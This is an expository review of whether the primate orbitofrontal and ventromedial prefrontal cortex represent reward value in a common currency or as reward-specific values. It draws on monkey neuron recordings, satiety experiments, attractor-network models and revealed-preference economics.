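# Common-currency and reward-specific value in the primate prefrontal cortex

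## The question, the brain regions and the basic terms

Common-currency value and reward-specific value are two accounts of how the brains of monkeys and people represent what a reward is worth. Suppose a thirsty and slightly hungry monkey is offered a choice between a squirt of juice and a piece of food. It chooses easily, although the two differ in taste, in texture and in the need they meet. Its brain might convert both options into amounts of one abstract quantity (common-currency value), much as a shop gives both apples and soap a price. It might instead keep separate values for juice and food (reward-specific value), scaled so that it can compare them and choose the larger. Or the monkey might follow a simpler rule, such as drinking first when thirsty, without working out a general worth for either option.

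### The orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Much of the evidence comes from two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain. One is the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Edmund Rolls (2025) describes it as the place where the pathways for taste, smell, touch, sight and hearing converge, after earlier areas have identified the stimulus. The activity of many neurons there varies with how much the animal values a reward. For example, some respond to water in the mouth only while the monkey is thirsty.

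The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, and it receives input from the OFC. In the imaging studies that Rolls reviews, activity in the OFC rose steadily with how pleasant people found warmth or cold on the hand, while activity in the vmPFC appeared when they had to decide, yes or no, whether to choose it. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, warn that some researchers use the two names as synonyms. Rolls (2021) argues in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* that rats may have no counterpart of most of the primate OFC. This makes rats a poor guide here and recordings from macaque monkeys especially important.

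A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. To measure it, researchers lower a fine electrode into a macaque's brain until the tip picks up the spikes of a single cell, then count them while the animal looks at pictures or tastes liquids. In one recording that Rolls reproduces, the experimenters counted spikes in the half second after a picture appeared and averaged the counts over about ten trials per picture. The neuron fired most to a square when the square meant that licking would bring sweet glucose. The experimenters then swapped the meanings, so that a triangle signalled glucose and the square signalled unpleasant salt water, and the neuron came to fire most to the triangle. Since the shapes hadn't changed, the firing rate was following the expected reward.

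In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. It averages over tens of thousands of neurons at a time, as Rolls points out, so it is much better at showing that a region responds to value than at showing which cells do.

### Subjective value

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) note in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* that the body has no sensory receptors for reward, and that a reward's value depends on the needs of the individual choosing it. Researchers therefore infer value from choices. Suppose a monkey chooses between a piece of food and some juice. It takes the food over one squirt of juice, takes three squirts over the food, and picks each about half the time when offered two squirts. The food is then worth two squirts to this monkey in its current state.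 After the monkey has had a long drink, the same food might be worth four squirts.

Subjective value is how much an individual values an option, inferred from what the individual will trade for it. Stott and Redish list its components as the size of the reward, its probability, the delay before it arrives and the effort needed to get it. Chandra Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines value by its effect on decisions and leaves aside its links with felt pleasure, as most of the field does.

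A monkey with orderly preferences behaves as if it compared amounts of value, but its brain may or may not contain such amounts. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered Euclidean geometry but need not know any. When researchers report that a neuron encodes subjective value, they mean that its firing rate rises or falls with a number they calculated from the animal's choices. Attention, vigour and the planned movement can also vary with that number.

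### Three claims about a value signal

The statement that the OFC represents value in a common currency can combine three claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for all three.

Equal scaling means that different rewards of equal value produce signals of similar size, so a piece of food worth two squirts of juice produces as large a signal as the two squirts do. A shared code means that the same neurons, firing in the same pattern, carry value whichever reward is on offer. A downstream neuron that had learned to respond to the value of juice could then respond to the value of food without further learning. Loss of identity means that the signal carries only the amount of value, so nobody could tell from it whether the reward was juice or food.

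A common scale requires only equal scaling, so values have comparable sizes but each stays tied to its own reward. A common currency also requires a value signal that means the same for every reward and does not itself indicate which reward it is about. Reward-specific value (economists call it goods-specific) is a value signal tied to one kind of reward. Several such signals can share a common scale.

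Usage in the field is looser than this. Stott and Redish call "a single, common scale of value" a common currency. Their glossary requires only a reliable relationship between a neuron's activity and the value of a specific option, so a neuron that tracks only the value of juice would qualify. Rolls sharply distinguishes a common scale from a common currency. In his account, the OFC represents each specific reward on the same scale, "with no conversion to a common currency".

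Each row below gives the firing rates, in spikes per second, of an imaginary pair of neurons. The examples show that one of the claims can be true when another is false.

| Pair of neurons | Juice worth 2 units | Food worth 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: one cell for juice, one for food | 20 and 0 | 0 and 20 |
| Side by side: one cell for value, one for identity | 20 and 8 | 20 and 2 |
| Mixed: both cells carry both | 28 and 12 | 22 and 18 |

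In the separate pair, each cell adds 10 spikes per second for every unit of value, but only for its own reward, so the cells have equal scaling without a shared code. In the side-by-side pair, the first cell fires at 20 for either reward and is a common currency by itself, while the second cell encodes the identity of the reward. In the mixed pair, neither cell is a clean value signal, but their rates add up to 40 in both columns, and the difference between them (16 for juice, 4 for food) shows which reward it is.

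So a population of neurons can carry both identity and value, and a cell further along can extract either by weighting its inputs suitably. The two accounts therefore need not exclude each other. Even the separate pair can yield a common currency, since a cell that adds the two rates gets 20 in both cases. Only experiments can settle whether the brain contains such a cell and whether choices depend on it.

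Recordings show that a similar ordering of values does not guarantee a shared code. *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* compared the activity of macaque neurons across two states of a task. Values kept the same arrangement relative to one another in both states. In the OFC, however, the direction in which population activity changed as value rose differed by an average of 77 degrees between the states. At 90 degrees, a readout suited to one state would be useless in the other. In the hippocampus, the difference was 34 degrees. *Abstract Value Encoding in Neural Populations But Not Single Neurons* (2023) reports something similar for safe and risky options. In five macaque brain regions, the codes for the two kinds of option had no detectable overlap, even when the monkeys valued the options equally. The codes may still be related, since *Average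 neural activity patterns for safe and risky offers*, a dataset of macaque recordings, describes a linear transform (a fixed set of weighted sums) that links them. These experiments varied the task and the risk, though, so neither result settles whether juice and food share a value code.

### Three positions

Sripada defends a common currency, in which the brain places unlike options on one continuous dimension of goodness and their positions on it drive the choice. This dimension is fine enough to register how much better one option is than another. Rolls holds that different subsets of OFC neurons represent the reward-specific values of different rewards on a common scale, and that these values stay separate until a decision is made further forward, in the vmPFC. Hayden and Niv argue that in many choices the brain computes no general value and relies on simple rules or directly learned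 tendencies to act.

Sripada and Rolls agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Sripada allows the brain to value an option's attributes separately before adding them up, so much of what Rolls describes could come before Sripada's common currency. They disagree about whether the brain also produces a value signal that doesn't specify which reward is on offer before it makes a choice. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. Some recent recordings lend them support. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) found OFC neurons in monkeys that tracked the value of whichever attribute the animal was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes.

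The answer matters for emotion because Rolls (2025) argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that each kind of unlearned reward or punisher produces its own kind of feeling, and a signal that doesn't specify the kind of reward or punisher could not by itself distinguish these feelings. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence because engineers train many systems with a single reward number, which leaves open whether such systems could have states that differ by kind of reward as well as by amount.

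### Cross-reward decoding and devaluation

Researchers distinguish these positions mainly with two tests. The first, cross-reward decoding, tests for a shared code. Researchers build a decoder by fitting weights to the firing rates of many neurons, or to the fMRI signal from many small patches of brain, so that the weighted sum best predicts the value on each trial. They fit the weights on juice trials, then apply them unchanged to food trials. If the decoder still predicts value, the two rewards share at least part of a code. A decoder fitted on juice for the separate pair in the table would give all its weight to the juice cell, so it would return zero for every food, regardless of the food's value.

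This is a stricter test than finding that one region responds to many rewards. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* treats such overlap as consistent with a general value code but not as proof of one. Two intermingled sets of neurons, one for each reward, would produce the same overlap in a scanner. The study also raises a problem with decoding. Better rewards usually attract more attention, so a decoder fitted only on rewards may have picked up salience (how much something matters) rather than value (how good or bad it is). Punishments help separate the two because a painful shock is highly salient and very bad.

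Even a clean success does not settle whether the activity reflects the reward's identity, because the side-by-side pair would pass the test. To test for identity, researchers match two rewards in value and check whether the activity still differs. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, taught thirty hungry people that certain symbols predicted one of two food odours, such as orange and popcorn, that each person found about equally pleasant. They averaged the brain activity that the symbols evoked into a template for each odour and compared the templates with activity on a later day. Patterns in the left lateral OFC resembled the expected odour's template more than the other odour's, and differences in pleasantness did not explain the result.

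Successful decoding across rewards also does not show that a cell scales both rewards equally. If a value cell responded twice as strongly to food as to equally valued juice, the decoder's predictions for food would still correlate perfectly with the true values, but an animal that relied on the cell would overrate food. Failure is ambiguous too. If one cell encodes the value of juice and another the value of food, a decoder fitted on juice misses the food cell, but one fitted on both rewards would learn to add the two cells' activity, which predicts the value of either reward.

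Devaluation means lowering the value of one reward, usually by feeding it to satiety, to test whether neuronal responses or behaviour change for that reward alone. In an experiment that Rolls describes, a macaque drank a 20 per cent glucose solution, 50 millilitres at a time, until it refused more. An OFC neuron that had fired to the taste of glucose gradually stopped responding to it, while its response to blackcurrant juice persisted. This effect, in which the reward just consumed loses value while others keep theirs, is called reward-specific or sensory-specific satiety. Neurons in the primary taste cortex, one stage earlier, do not stop responding in this way. The OFC neuron's response therefore reflected the value of the glucose to the monkey, not just its taste.

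The neuron responded to both liquids, and a common-currency neuron would have behaved the same way, because the glucose had lost its value and the juice had not. A neuron that responds to only one reward and follows that reward's value up and down would be stronger evidence for reward-specific value. The effect of satiety does show that, at or before the point where the value signal arises, the brain keeps track of which reward the animal has had enough of. Rolls proposes that the connections from the taste cortex onto an OFC neuron weaken with use during a meal, so a different food can still excite the same neuron easily.

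Researchers can also measure devaluation by how animals trade one reward against another. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, one lost value faster than the other. The monkeys' choices and the responses of OFC neurons both shifted in line with this difference.

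## Theoretical arguments for a single currency and for separate values

If a monkey will give up at most two squirts of juice for a piece of food, its brain must have some way to compare food with juice. Some theorists infer that the brain uses a general value signal. Rolls infers that it uses separate signals of matched size, because each reward serves a different need and because an animal must still know which reward to expect after it chooses.

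### From economic utility to a currency in the brain

The idea of a single value came from economics. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge a gamble by what the winnings would be worth to them, which rises more slowly than the sum of money. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few rules of consistency, every outcome can be assigned a number, or utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. One of these rules, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers tea to milk and milk to water also prefer tea to water.

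The theorem derives numbers from choices. Sripada therefore distinguishes economists' utility, which summarises a person's preferences, from the value neuroeconomists propose, which produces them. The theorem provides no support for the neuroeconomists' theory, in which an option's position on a scale of goodness is a brain state and changing that state would change the choice.

Students of animal behaviour reached a similar idea from the fact that an animal can do only one thing at a time. David McFarland and Richard Sibly took the title of *The behavioural final common path* (1975) from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who had called the motor neuron the final common path because every reflex that uses a muscle must act through it. They argued that because a bird cannot feed and court at once, its tendencies to do each must be compared somewhere on a common scale, and the stronger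 one determines what it does. Each tendency depends on both the animal's internal state and what it perceives, so mild hunger near rich food can produce as strong a tendency to feed as severe hunger near poor food. McFarland and Sibly drew lines through such equivalent combinations, like contour lines on a map.

In *Neural economics and the biological substrates of valuation* (2002), Read Montague and Gregory Berns proposed that the circuit linking the OFC to the striatum converts different kinds of future reward into an internal currency. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps to select and learn actions. Montague and Berns described this currency as a common scale for comparing rewards, whereas Rolls would later distinguish a common currency from a common scale.

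### The "how else?" argument

An old argument, which Sripada calls "How else?", underlies much of this work. According to this argument, an animal without a common value could hardly keep track of its trade-offs between unlike goods, because it would have difficulty both storing them and correcting them after experience.

An animal could compare rewards by storing an exchange rate for each pair, such as two squirts of juice for one piece of food, or by storing a value for each reward. With 100 kinds of reward, it would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 exchange rates but only 100 values, since the exchange rate between any two rewards is the ratio of their values. Rolls puts the number of primary reinforcers, the stimuli that reward or punish without learning, at about 100, and learned rewards add to that.

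If one food stops providing its usual benefit, the animal with the list has to correct 99 rates, while the animal with values has to correct only one number. The rates on the list can also be inconsistent with each other, whereas rates derived from values on a single scale cannot. For example, the list might set a toy equal to three pieces of food and a piece of food equal to two squirts of juice, but a toy equal to one squirt instead of six.

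Ranking the rewards from best to worst would need even less storage, but a ranking does not show whether three squirts of juice make up for losing the food. Sripada's common currency therefore has to register amounts, not just order.

The argument makes a strong case against the list of rates. It makes almost no case against Rolls, because all the savings come from giving each reward a comparable number. They do not depend on the same neurons carrying every number, or on the numbers losing their labels. A hundred reward-specific values on a common scale also take up a hundred numbers, and a food that disappoints still needs only one correction. McFarland and Sibly's argument has the same limit, since hunger and thirst can each keep a separate signal up to the moment at which they compete. (Hayden and Niv would answer "how else?" differently, with simple rules and learned tendencies to act.)

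### The good-based model

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa gave the most detailed account of how a brain might choose by value in *Neurobiology of economic choice* (2011). In his good-based model, the brain first computes a value for each good on offer by combining everything that affects its worth, including what it is, how much there is, how likely it is to arrive, how long the wait will be and how much effort it will take. For example, four squirts of juice with a 50 per cent chance of delivery might be worth 2, minus 0.5 for a long reach, for a total of 1.5. The brain then compares this total with those of the other goods and selects one. It works out which movement will obtain that good only after selecting it.

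The brain computes these values at the time of choice, so it can evaluate a combination of amount, delay and effort that it has never encountered. It also computes each good's value independently of the other goods on offer, which makes choices transitive. If food is worth 6, juice 4 and water 3 regardless of the alternatives, an animal that prefers food to juice and juice to water will also prefer food to water.

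The main alternatives to the good-based model attach values to actions, so a choice is a competition between plans such as reaching left and reaching right. Suppose an experimenter swaps two cups just before the monkey reaches. In the good-based model, the decision stays the same and only the reach has to change. In an action-based model, each value has to be reassigned to the opposite action before the competition can produce the correct choice.

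Padoa-Schioppa calls the values in his model abstract, meaning that they do not depend on where a good is located or which movement is needed to obtain it. A signal can be abstract in this sense and still represent only the value of apple juice.

Rolls agrees with him that an animal chooses between rewards before it chooses an action. In *The orbitofrontal cortex and beyond*, Rolls and Grabenhorst (2008) assign these two choices to different brain areas. Rolls thinks this separation helps learning, because an animal can learn in a single trial that a new object tastes sweet and then compare that reward with others before it has found any action that obtains it. So the good-based model does not by itself count against reward-specific value.

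### Rolls's case for separate rewards

Genes could wire fixed responses to particular stimuli, as they do when chickens peck at small grains, but Rolls argues that a long list of such pairings would take a great deal of genetic information and leave behaviour inflexible. Genes that make a stimulus rewarding leave the action open. In one of Rolls's examples, a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food, which shows that no fixed link connects the food to the movement.

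Different rewards meet different needs. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, lists salty taste as a reward for an animal short of salt and sweet taste as a reward for one short of energy. His list also includes touch, grooming, sleep and novelty as rewards, and bitter tastes and the smell of decay as punishers. Each need has to change the value of the reward that meets it, so blood sugar and stomach stretching must change the value of food, and fluid loss must change the value of water. If hunger acted on a general value signal, it would make water more attractive too.

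Rewards must also be scaled relative to one another, because an animal that always chose food over water would die of thirst. Rolls and Grabenhorst argue that rewards should have roughly equal maximum potency, so that the animal sometimes chooses each of them. Rolls later ties the scaling more closely to evolutionary fitness. In his account, an animal should choose water when lack of water is the greater threat, and should sometimes choose sexual behaviour, but probably less often than eating or drinking.

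Good choices require the values of different rewards to be scaled sensibly along their whole range, not just matched at their peaks. If two rewards both peaked at 10 but one rose early in deprivation and the other late, the animal would choose poorly whenever its needs were moderate. The scaling need not occur in the OFC. Natural selection acts on what an animal does, and stronger connections from a weak signal to the decision network would have the same effect on behaviour as a stronger signal.

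Satiety also has to be specific to each reward. If eating lowered the value of everything, a well-fed monkey would stop drinking. Reward-specific satiety makes the animal switch to other rewards, so that over time it obtains a range of nutrients. Rolls proposes that the effect applies to every kind of reward but not to punishers. Neither this argument nor the OFC recordings of satiety establish whether the brain later combines these separate values.

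The last step of the argument is that the decision must specify which reward was selected. The action is still open, so the animal needs this information to look for a way of getting the reward. Rolls and Grabenhorst argue that a decision that produced only "reward" would be useless to a hungry person because it would not direct the person to food. Rolls adds that when a reward arrives, the animal must also be able to tell whether it is the one it was seeking.

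Rolls makes an exception for a case where a general signal could be useful. An animal short of a particular vitamin usually has no inborn liking for foods that contain it. It eats such a food by chance, its condition improves some time later, and it comes to prefer that flavour. Rolls suggests that the animal learns from a quite general improvement in its state, so genes need not specify a reward for every nutrient. His account therefore includes a signal that does not identify the need, though this signal teaches the animal what to like and takes no part in the choice itself.

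### A change of wording

In the abstract of their 2008 review, Rolls and Grabenhorst wrote that the OFC provides "a representation of each specific reward in a common currency". In the corresponding sentence of a later review, *The orbitofrontal cortex and emotion in health and disease, including depression* (published online in September 2017 and in print in 2019), Rolls wrote that the OFC represents each reward's value on the same scale, "with no conversion to a common currency". The new wording, which Rolls kept in 2025, looks like a reversal of the earlier claim.

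In the body of their 2008 review, Rolls and Grabenhorst deny that the OFC represents general reward, and they write of the decision that "the winner is not a general reward". By a common currency they meant only that specific rewards can compete on roughly equal terms, so that a few of them do not monopolise behaviour. Rolls now calls this a common scale. Grabenhorst and Rolls, in *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex*, similarly use the term "common value scale".

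In 2023, Rolls explained that he avoids the older term "common currency" because it can mean a general representation of reward, a usage for which he cites the physiologist Michel Cabanac. He kept the same view when he changed the term, so the 2008 abstract is not evidence that he once believed in a general value signal. Other authors' use of "currency" needs the same careful reading. Montague and Berns explained theirs as a common scale, and Rolls might accept most of what they meant.

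### How separate values can compete

Rolls's account requires a food signal and a water signal to compete directly. As the mechanism, he uses an attractor network, a model of a small patch of cortex whose activity tends to settle into one of a few stable patterns.

The network has one pool of neurons for each option, and each pool receives its option's value as a steady input. Neurons within a pool excite one another through connections that earlier learning has strengthened, so a pool that fires fast helps to keep itself firing (recurrent excitation). Every pool also drives a shared set of inhibitory neurons, which suppress all the pools.

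At first all the pools fire slowly. Neurons fire at partly random moments, and even with the inputs on, the network may stay in this state until a chance burst of spikes moves it out. The pool with the larger input usually starts to fire faster than the others. As its firing rate rises, it recruits more inhibition, which acts on every pool. Only the leading pool has enough recurrent excitation to offset this inhibition, so it eventually fires at a high rate while the rest fall almost silent.

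A toy version, far simpler than the simulations of individual spiking neurons that Rolls relies on, shows the arithmetic. Food is worth 6 and water 4. At each step, a pool's new rate is its input, plus twice its own previous rate (recurrent excitation), minus the sum of both pools' previous rates (shared inhibition). Rates stay between 0 and 40, and both pools start at 0. The animal then becomes thirsty, which raises the value of water to 9 and leaves food at 6.

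| Step | Food pool (food 6, water 4) | Water pool (food 6, water 4) | Food pool (food 6, water 9) | Water pool (food 6, water 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Food wins until thirst changes one of the inputs, and then water wins. The network does not have to convert food and water into a third quantity before comparing them. The winning pool reaches 40 in both cases, so its final rate indicates which option won but not what that option was worth. If both inputs then stop, the rule keeps the winner at 40 and the loser at 0. In Rolls's account, the winning neurons keep firing in this way, which maintains the goal while the animal acts.

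Noise makes the choice probabilistic. In the earlier example of food at 6 and water at 4, chance spikes might make the first rates 3.5 for food and 6.5 for water. Water then keeps its lead and wins, although it is worth less. An error of the same size, 2.5 in each pool, would not reverse the choice between food at 6 and water at 9. Mistakes are therefore most common when the values are close, and each option wins half the time when the inputs are equal.

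That last property matters for equal scaling because researchers infer that two rewards have equal value when the monkey chooses each equally often. If the monkey chooses with such a network, two rewards of equal value must deliver equal inputs to it. Equal scaling at the point of comparison therefore follows from how researchers measure subjective value, and finding it there would not favour either side.

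Once a network has settled on a choice, it no longer holds the exact values of the options, so Rolls and Grabenhorst argue that another area must continue to represent them. They propose that the OFC represents the values and that area 10, part of the vmPFC, makes the choice. In *From affective value to decision-making in the prefrontal cortex*, Grabenhorst, Rolls and Parris tested this division by applying warmth and cold to the hands of twelve participants.

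Rolls and Grabenhorst suggest that the same kind of circuit could both represent value and make choices. Where strong inputs drive the neurons, firing rates would follow value smoothly, and where recurrent connections dominate, the network would settle on one option. They also use the model to explain why the brain represents so many rewards close together. Connections within a cortical network reach only a few millimetres, so rewards that compete in one network must be represented near one another.

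### What has to stay attached to a value

Rolls argues that a monkey cannot tell what to reach for from a value of 9 alone. This rules out a brain that discards the identity of the goods, but not one that keeps identity alongside a general value. The leading common-currency theories do not propose that the decision consists of a value alone. In the good-based model, for example, the comparison ends with a chosen good. A value attached to a label, such as "water: 9" or "left cup: 9", is enough to guide a reach, and the neurons that supply the 9 could also supply the value of food.

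General value neurons face a problem when two options appear together, because the same neurons cannot signal values of 6 and 9 at once. The brain could evaluate the options in turn, remembering the first value while it computes the second, or it could use two sets of general value neurons, one for each option. Separate neurons for food and water avoid this problem when one option is food and the other is water.

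Networks with a separate pool for each reward also have a problem when the options are of the same kind. If a monkey must choose between two squirts of juice in the left cup and three in the right, a network with one pool for juice and one for food cannot make the choice, because both cups activate the juice pool. It needs a pool for each cup. The left-cup pool must then respond in the same way to the value of juice on one trial and the value of food on the next, which amounts to a shared code at the point of choice. Cup pools would also have an advantage in learning. Rolls describes a network trained on the inputs it must decide between. Pools for particular rewards would need new training for each new reward, whereas pools for positions could be reused.

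The best theoretical reason for combining values is that some options bring several rewards at once. Sripada notes that in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, the expected value of an action can be a weighted sum of different aims, such as nourishment and safety. Animals face the same task with bundles of rewards, such as those Pastor-Bernier and colleagues offered their monkeys. Suppose a slice of melon offers 4 units of food value and 5 of water value, while bread offers 6 of food value alone. The animal should prefer the melon, by 9 units to 6, but only if something adds the 4 to the 5. A cell that adds them responds in the same way to a unit of food value and a unit of water value, so its firing rate does not show how much came from each.

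The brain still needs separate values before it adds them into a total. Once the animal is no longer thirsty, the melon's water value might fall from 5 to 1, which lowers the melon's total to 5, below the bread's. If the brain had stored only the original total of 9, it could not work out how much to subtract.

Costs must also be on the same scale as rewards. Rolls and Grabenhorst hold that the brain must subtract the cost of obtaining a reward from the reward's value, probably before the decision network, but they leave open how it does so. Subtracting the cost of effort from the value of juice requires both to be in the same units.

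The arguments suggest that separate values feed into a total for each option, and that this total stays linked to its option. Sripada would count this as a common currency, since his definition allows a value to be labelled with its option. Rolls could accept most of it as well, because his network already takes one input per option, but he would have to add that the input can mix rewards of different kinds.

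The inhibitory neurons in his network also carry a signal that ignores the kind of reward. They respond to all the pools together, so at the first step in the table they would register a total of 10 before the thirst and 15 after it. This total does not show what any one option is worth. But early in a choice, each neuron's firing would rise with the value of food or of water, so an experimenter recording from one might well report a common currency. To find a common currency that could drive choice, researchers need neurons that follow the value of a single option, whatever reward it contains.

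### Value as distance from several goals

Rolls holds that evolution sets the scale of each reward, while the good-based model assumes that the brain can put goods into common units. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield address the origin of these values in *Where does value come from?* (2019). In reinforcement learning, an engineer usually writes the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each event earns, but nobody writes one for an animal. Drawing on existing theories, Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals track their current and desired internal states along several dimensions and try to reduce the distance between them. In their view, an outcome is valuable to the extent that it brings the animal closer to its goals.

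Suppose a monkey is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. By the simplest measure, straight-line distance, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from its goal, or set-point. One unit of water would reduce the distance to 4.24, so it is worth 0.76. One unit of food would reduce it to 4.47, so it is worth 0.53, and the monkey should drink. After four units of water, the monkey is no longer thirsty. Another unit would take it past its goal and have a slightly negative value, while a unit of food is now worth 1. This produces reward-specific satiety without a separate mechanism. Sripada accepts such set-points as part of a common-currency theory because value need not rise steadily with the amount of a good.

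The proposal combines separate goals with a single number. The distance of 5 does not show whether the monkey needs food or water, but the brain must track the two shortfalls separately to calculate it. Evolution would still have to determine how large a shortage of water counts as equal to a given shortage of energy, so it would set the units of the goals instead of the strengths of the rewards.

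Distance from bodily goals also fails to explain some of the satiety that Rolls describes. A macaque that had drunk glucose solution until it wanted no more still accepted blackcurrant juice, though both supply sugar and water. A goal-based theory could explain this only by treating variety, or particular flavours, as goals in their own right.

The value of a reward also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the monkey's energy shortage grows from 3 to 8 while its water shortage stays at 4. Its straight-line distance from the goal is then 8.94, and one unit of water reduces this to 8.54, so hunger has lowered the value of that unit from 0.76 to 0.40. If distance is instead the sum of the shortages, a unit of water is worth 1 however hungry the monkey is, which matches Rolls's requirement that hunger raise the value of food and leave the value of water unchanged. Choices between small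 amounts of water and salt would not distinguish the two measures, because under straight-line distance hunger reduces both values by the same proportion. The amount of work a monkey will do for water as it grows hungrier might distinguish them, provided that a given effort always offsets the same amount of value and is not itself part of the distance.

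## What choice behaviour shows about value

Animals often trade one kind of reward for another at steady rates, which suggests that they value each reward by some consistent measure. Economists have worked out exactly what consistent choice implies, and psychologists have collected many cases in which people choose inconsistently.

### Revealed preference

Economists cannot observe preferences, so they infer them from choices and call them revealed preferences. If a customer buys tea when coffee costs the same, economists conclude that the customer prefers tea.

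A person's choices can contradict one another. Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday oranges cost $2 and apples $1, and the shopper buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday oranges cost $1 and apples $2, and the shopper buys 2 oranges and 3 apples. Each basket cost $8, but on either day the other basket would have cost only $7, leaving a dollar for one more piece of fruit. If more fruit is always better, no set of values for the baskets can explain both purchases.

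If a chooser's choices do not contradict one another, an economist can give every option a number so that the chooser always takes the option with the highest one. More than one set of numbers will work. If a monkey prefers juice to milk and milk to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe its preferences, but so do 100, 2 and 1. The choices also do not show that the chooser's nervous system represents any such numbers. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm, which has about 300 neurons and no cortex, chooses as if it maximised utility.

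### Monkeys choosing between bundles

In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) tested whether two rhesus monkeys chose consistently between bundles of two liquids. A touchscreen showed two bundles, each with one bar per liquid, and a higher bar meant more of that liquid. The monkey touched one bundle and received both of its liquids, half a second apart.

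The experimenters kept one bundle fixed as a reference. In the second bundle, they set the amount of one liquid and varied the amount of the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. If a monkey is indifferent between 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and a bundle of 0.4 ml of blackcurrant with 0.1 ml of grape, it will give up 0.2 ml of blackcurrant for 0.1 ml of grape. An indifference curve is a line through all the bundles a monkey finds equally attractive.

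One monkey traded blackcurrant for grape at about this rate, and the other gave up 0.2 ml of blackcurrant for 0.4 ml of water. Lemon juice had a negative value, since a monkey needed an extra 0.1 ml of blackcurrant to accept an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 ml of lemon juice. After drinking 100 to 175 ml of grape juice, both monkeys gave up less blackcurrant for extra grape juice. The monkeys were taking both liquids into account, because a monkey that cared about only one would have produced vertical or horizontal curves.

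The curves for each pair of liquids never crossed, as consistency requires, and they predicted new choices well. The experimenters fitted a model to some of the data and measured 228 further points of indifference. The predictions missed these points by an average of 0.02 ml when the fit left out only those points, and by 0.04 ml when it left out the whole curve. In the tests of transitivity, the monkeys chose against the predicted order in at most 13 per cent of trials on average. They went against their direct preferences about as often, which suggests occasional lapses rather than a cycle of preferences. They also passed an economic test called the weak axiom of revealed preference, since the bundle they preferred out of two remained their favourite when the experimenters added a third.

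Some of these tests were easy because one bundle held more of both liquids, so a monkey had only to want more. In others it had to accept less of one liquid to get more of another, and it still chose consistently. The results are good evidence of orderly trade-offs between familiar liquids, but the monkeys had practised for months and all the goods were drinks. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, report OFC activity that follows the monkeys' indifference curves. Still, we cannot tell from orderly trade-offs how a monkey arrives at its choice. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a parallel study of people, leaves open whether preferences exist before a choice or people construct them while choosing.

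### The same choices without an overall value

A procedure that does not compute the value of each option can produce all the same choices as one that does. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, proved this for a large class of choices between two options.

Suppose gamble A offers an 80 per cent chance of 5 drops of juice, and gamble B a 50 per cent chance of 10. A chooser that multiplies probability by amount gets 4 for A and 5 for B, so it takes B. A chooser using Piantadosi and Hayden's rule instead divides the difference in each attribute by that attribute's average, which gives 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46 for probability and 5 / 7.5 = 0.67 for amount. The relative difference is larger for amount, so this chooser compares only the amounts and also takes B. If A offered 7 drops, the relative difference in amount would fall to 0.35, and the second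 chooser would compare only the probabilities and take A. The first chooser would also take A, because A's expected value would rise to 5.6.

A similar rearrangement works for bundles, such as the earlier melon (4 units of food value and 5 of water value) and bread (6 of food value). A chooser can compare the totals, 9 and 6, or first compare the options on each attribute. The melon is 2 units worse as food and 5 better as water, so it is 3 better overall. Both methods always give the same choice if an option's value is the sum of separate contributions from its attributes. These contributions need not increase linearly, so curved indifference curves do not rule out the second method.

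An animal choosing between bundles therefore does not have to compute a total for each one, but it still has to add a difference in food to a difference in water, which requires a common scale. The result, 3, also does not show which reward it came from.

Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a *Commentary* on Piantadosi and Hayden's paper, objected that the rule doesn't work for choices between apple juice and orange juice. Flavours, unlike probabilities, can't be ranked by size, so the chooser has to compare their subjective values. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, answered that the brain could look up a number for each flavour. If apple is worth 3 a drop and orange 2, a chooser using the rule can decide between two drops of apple and four of orange by comparing flavour and amount separately, without computing the totals of 6 and 8. This meets the objection, but the 3 and the 2 are already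 values of unlike goods on one scale, so the rule still needs a common scale even though it doesn't need a total for each option.

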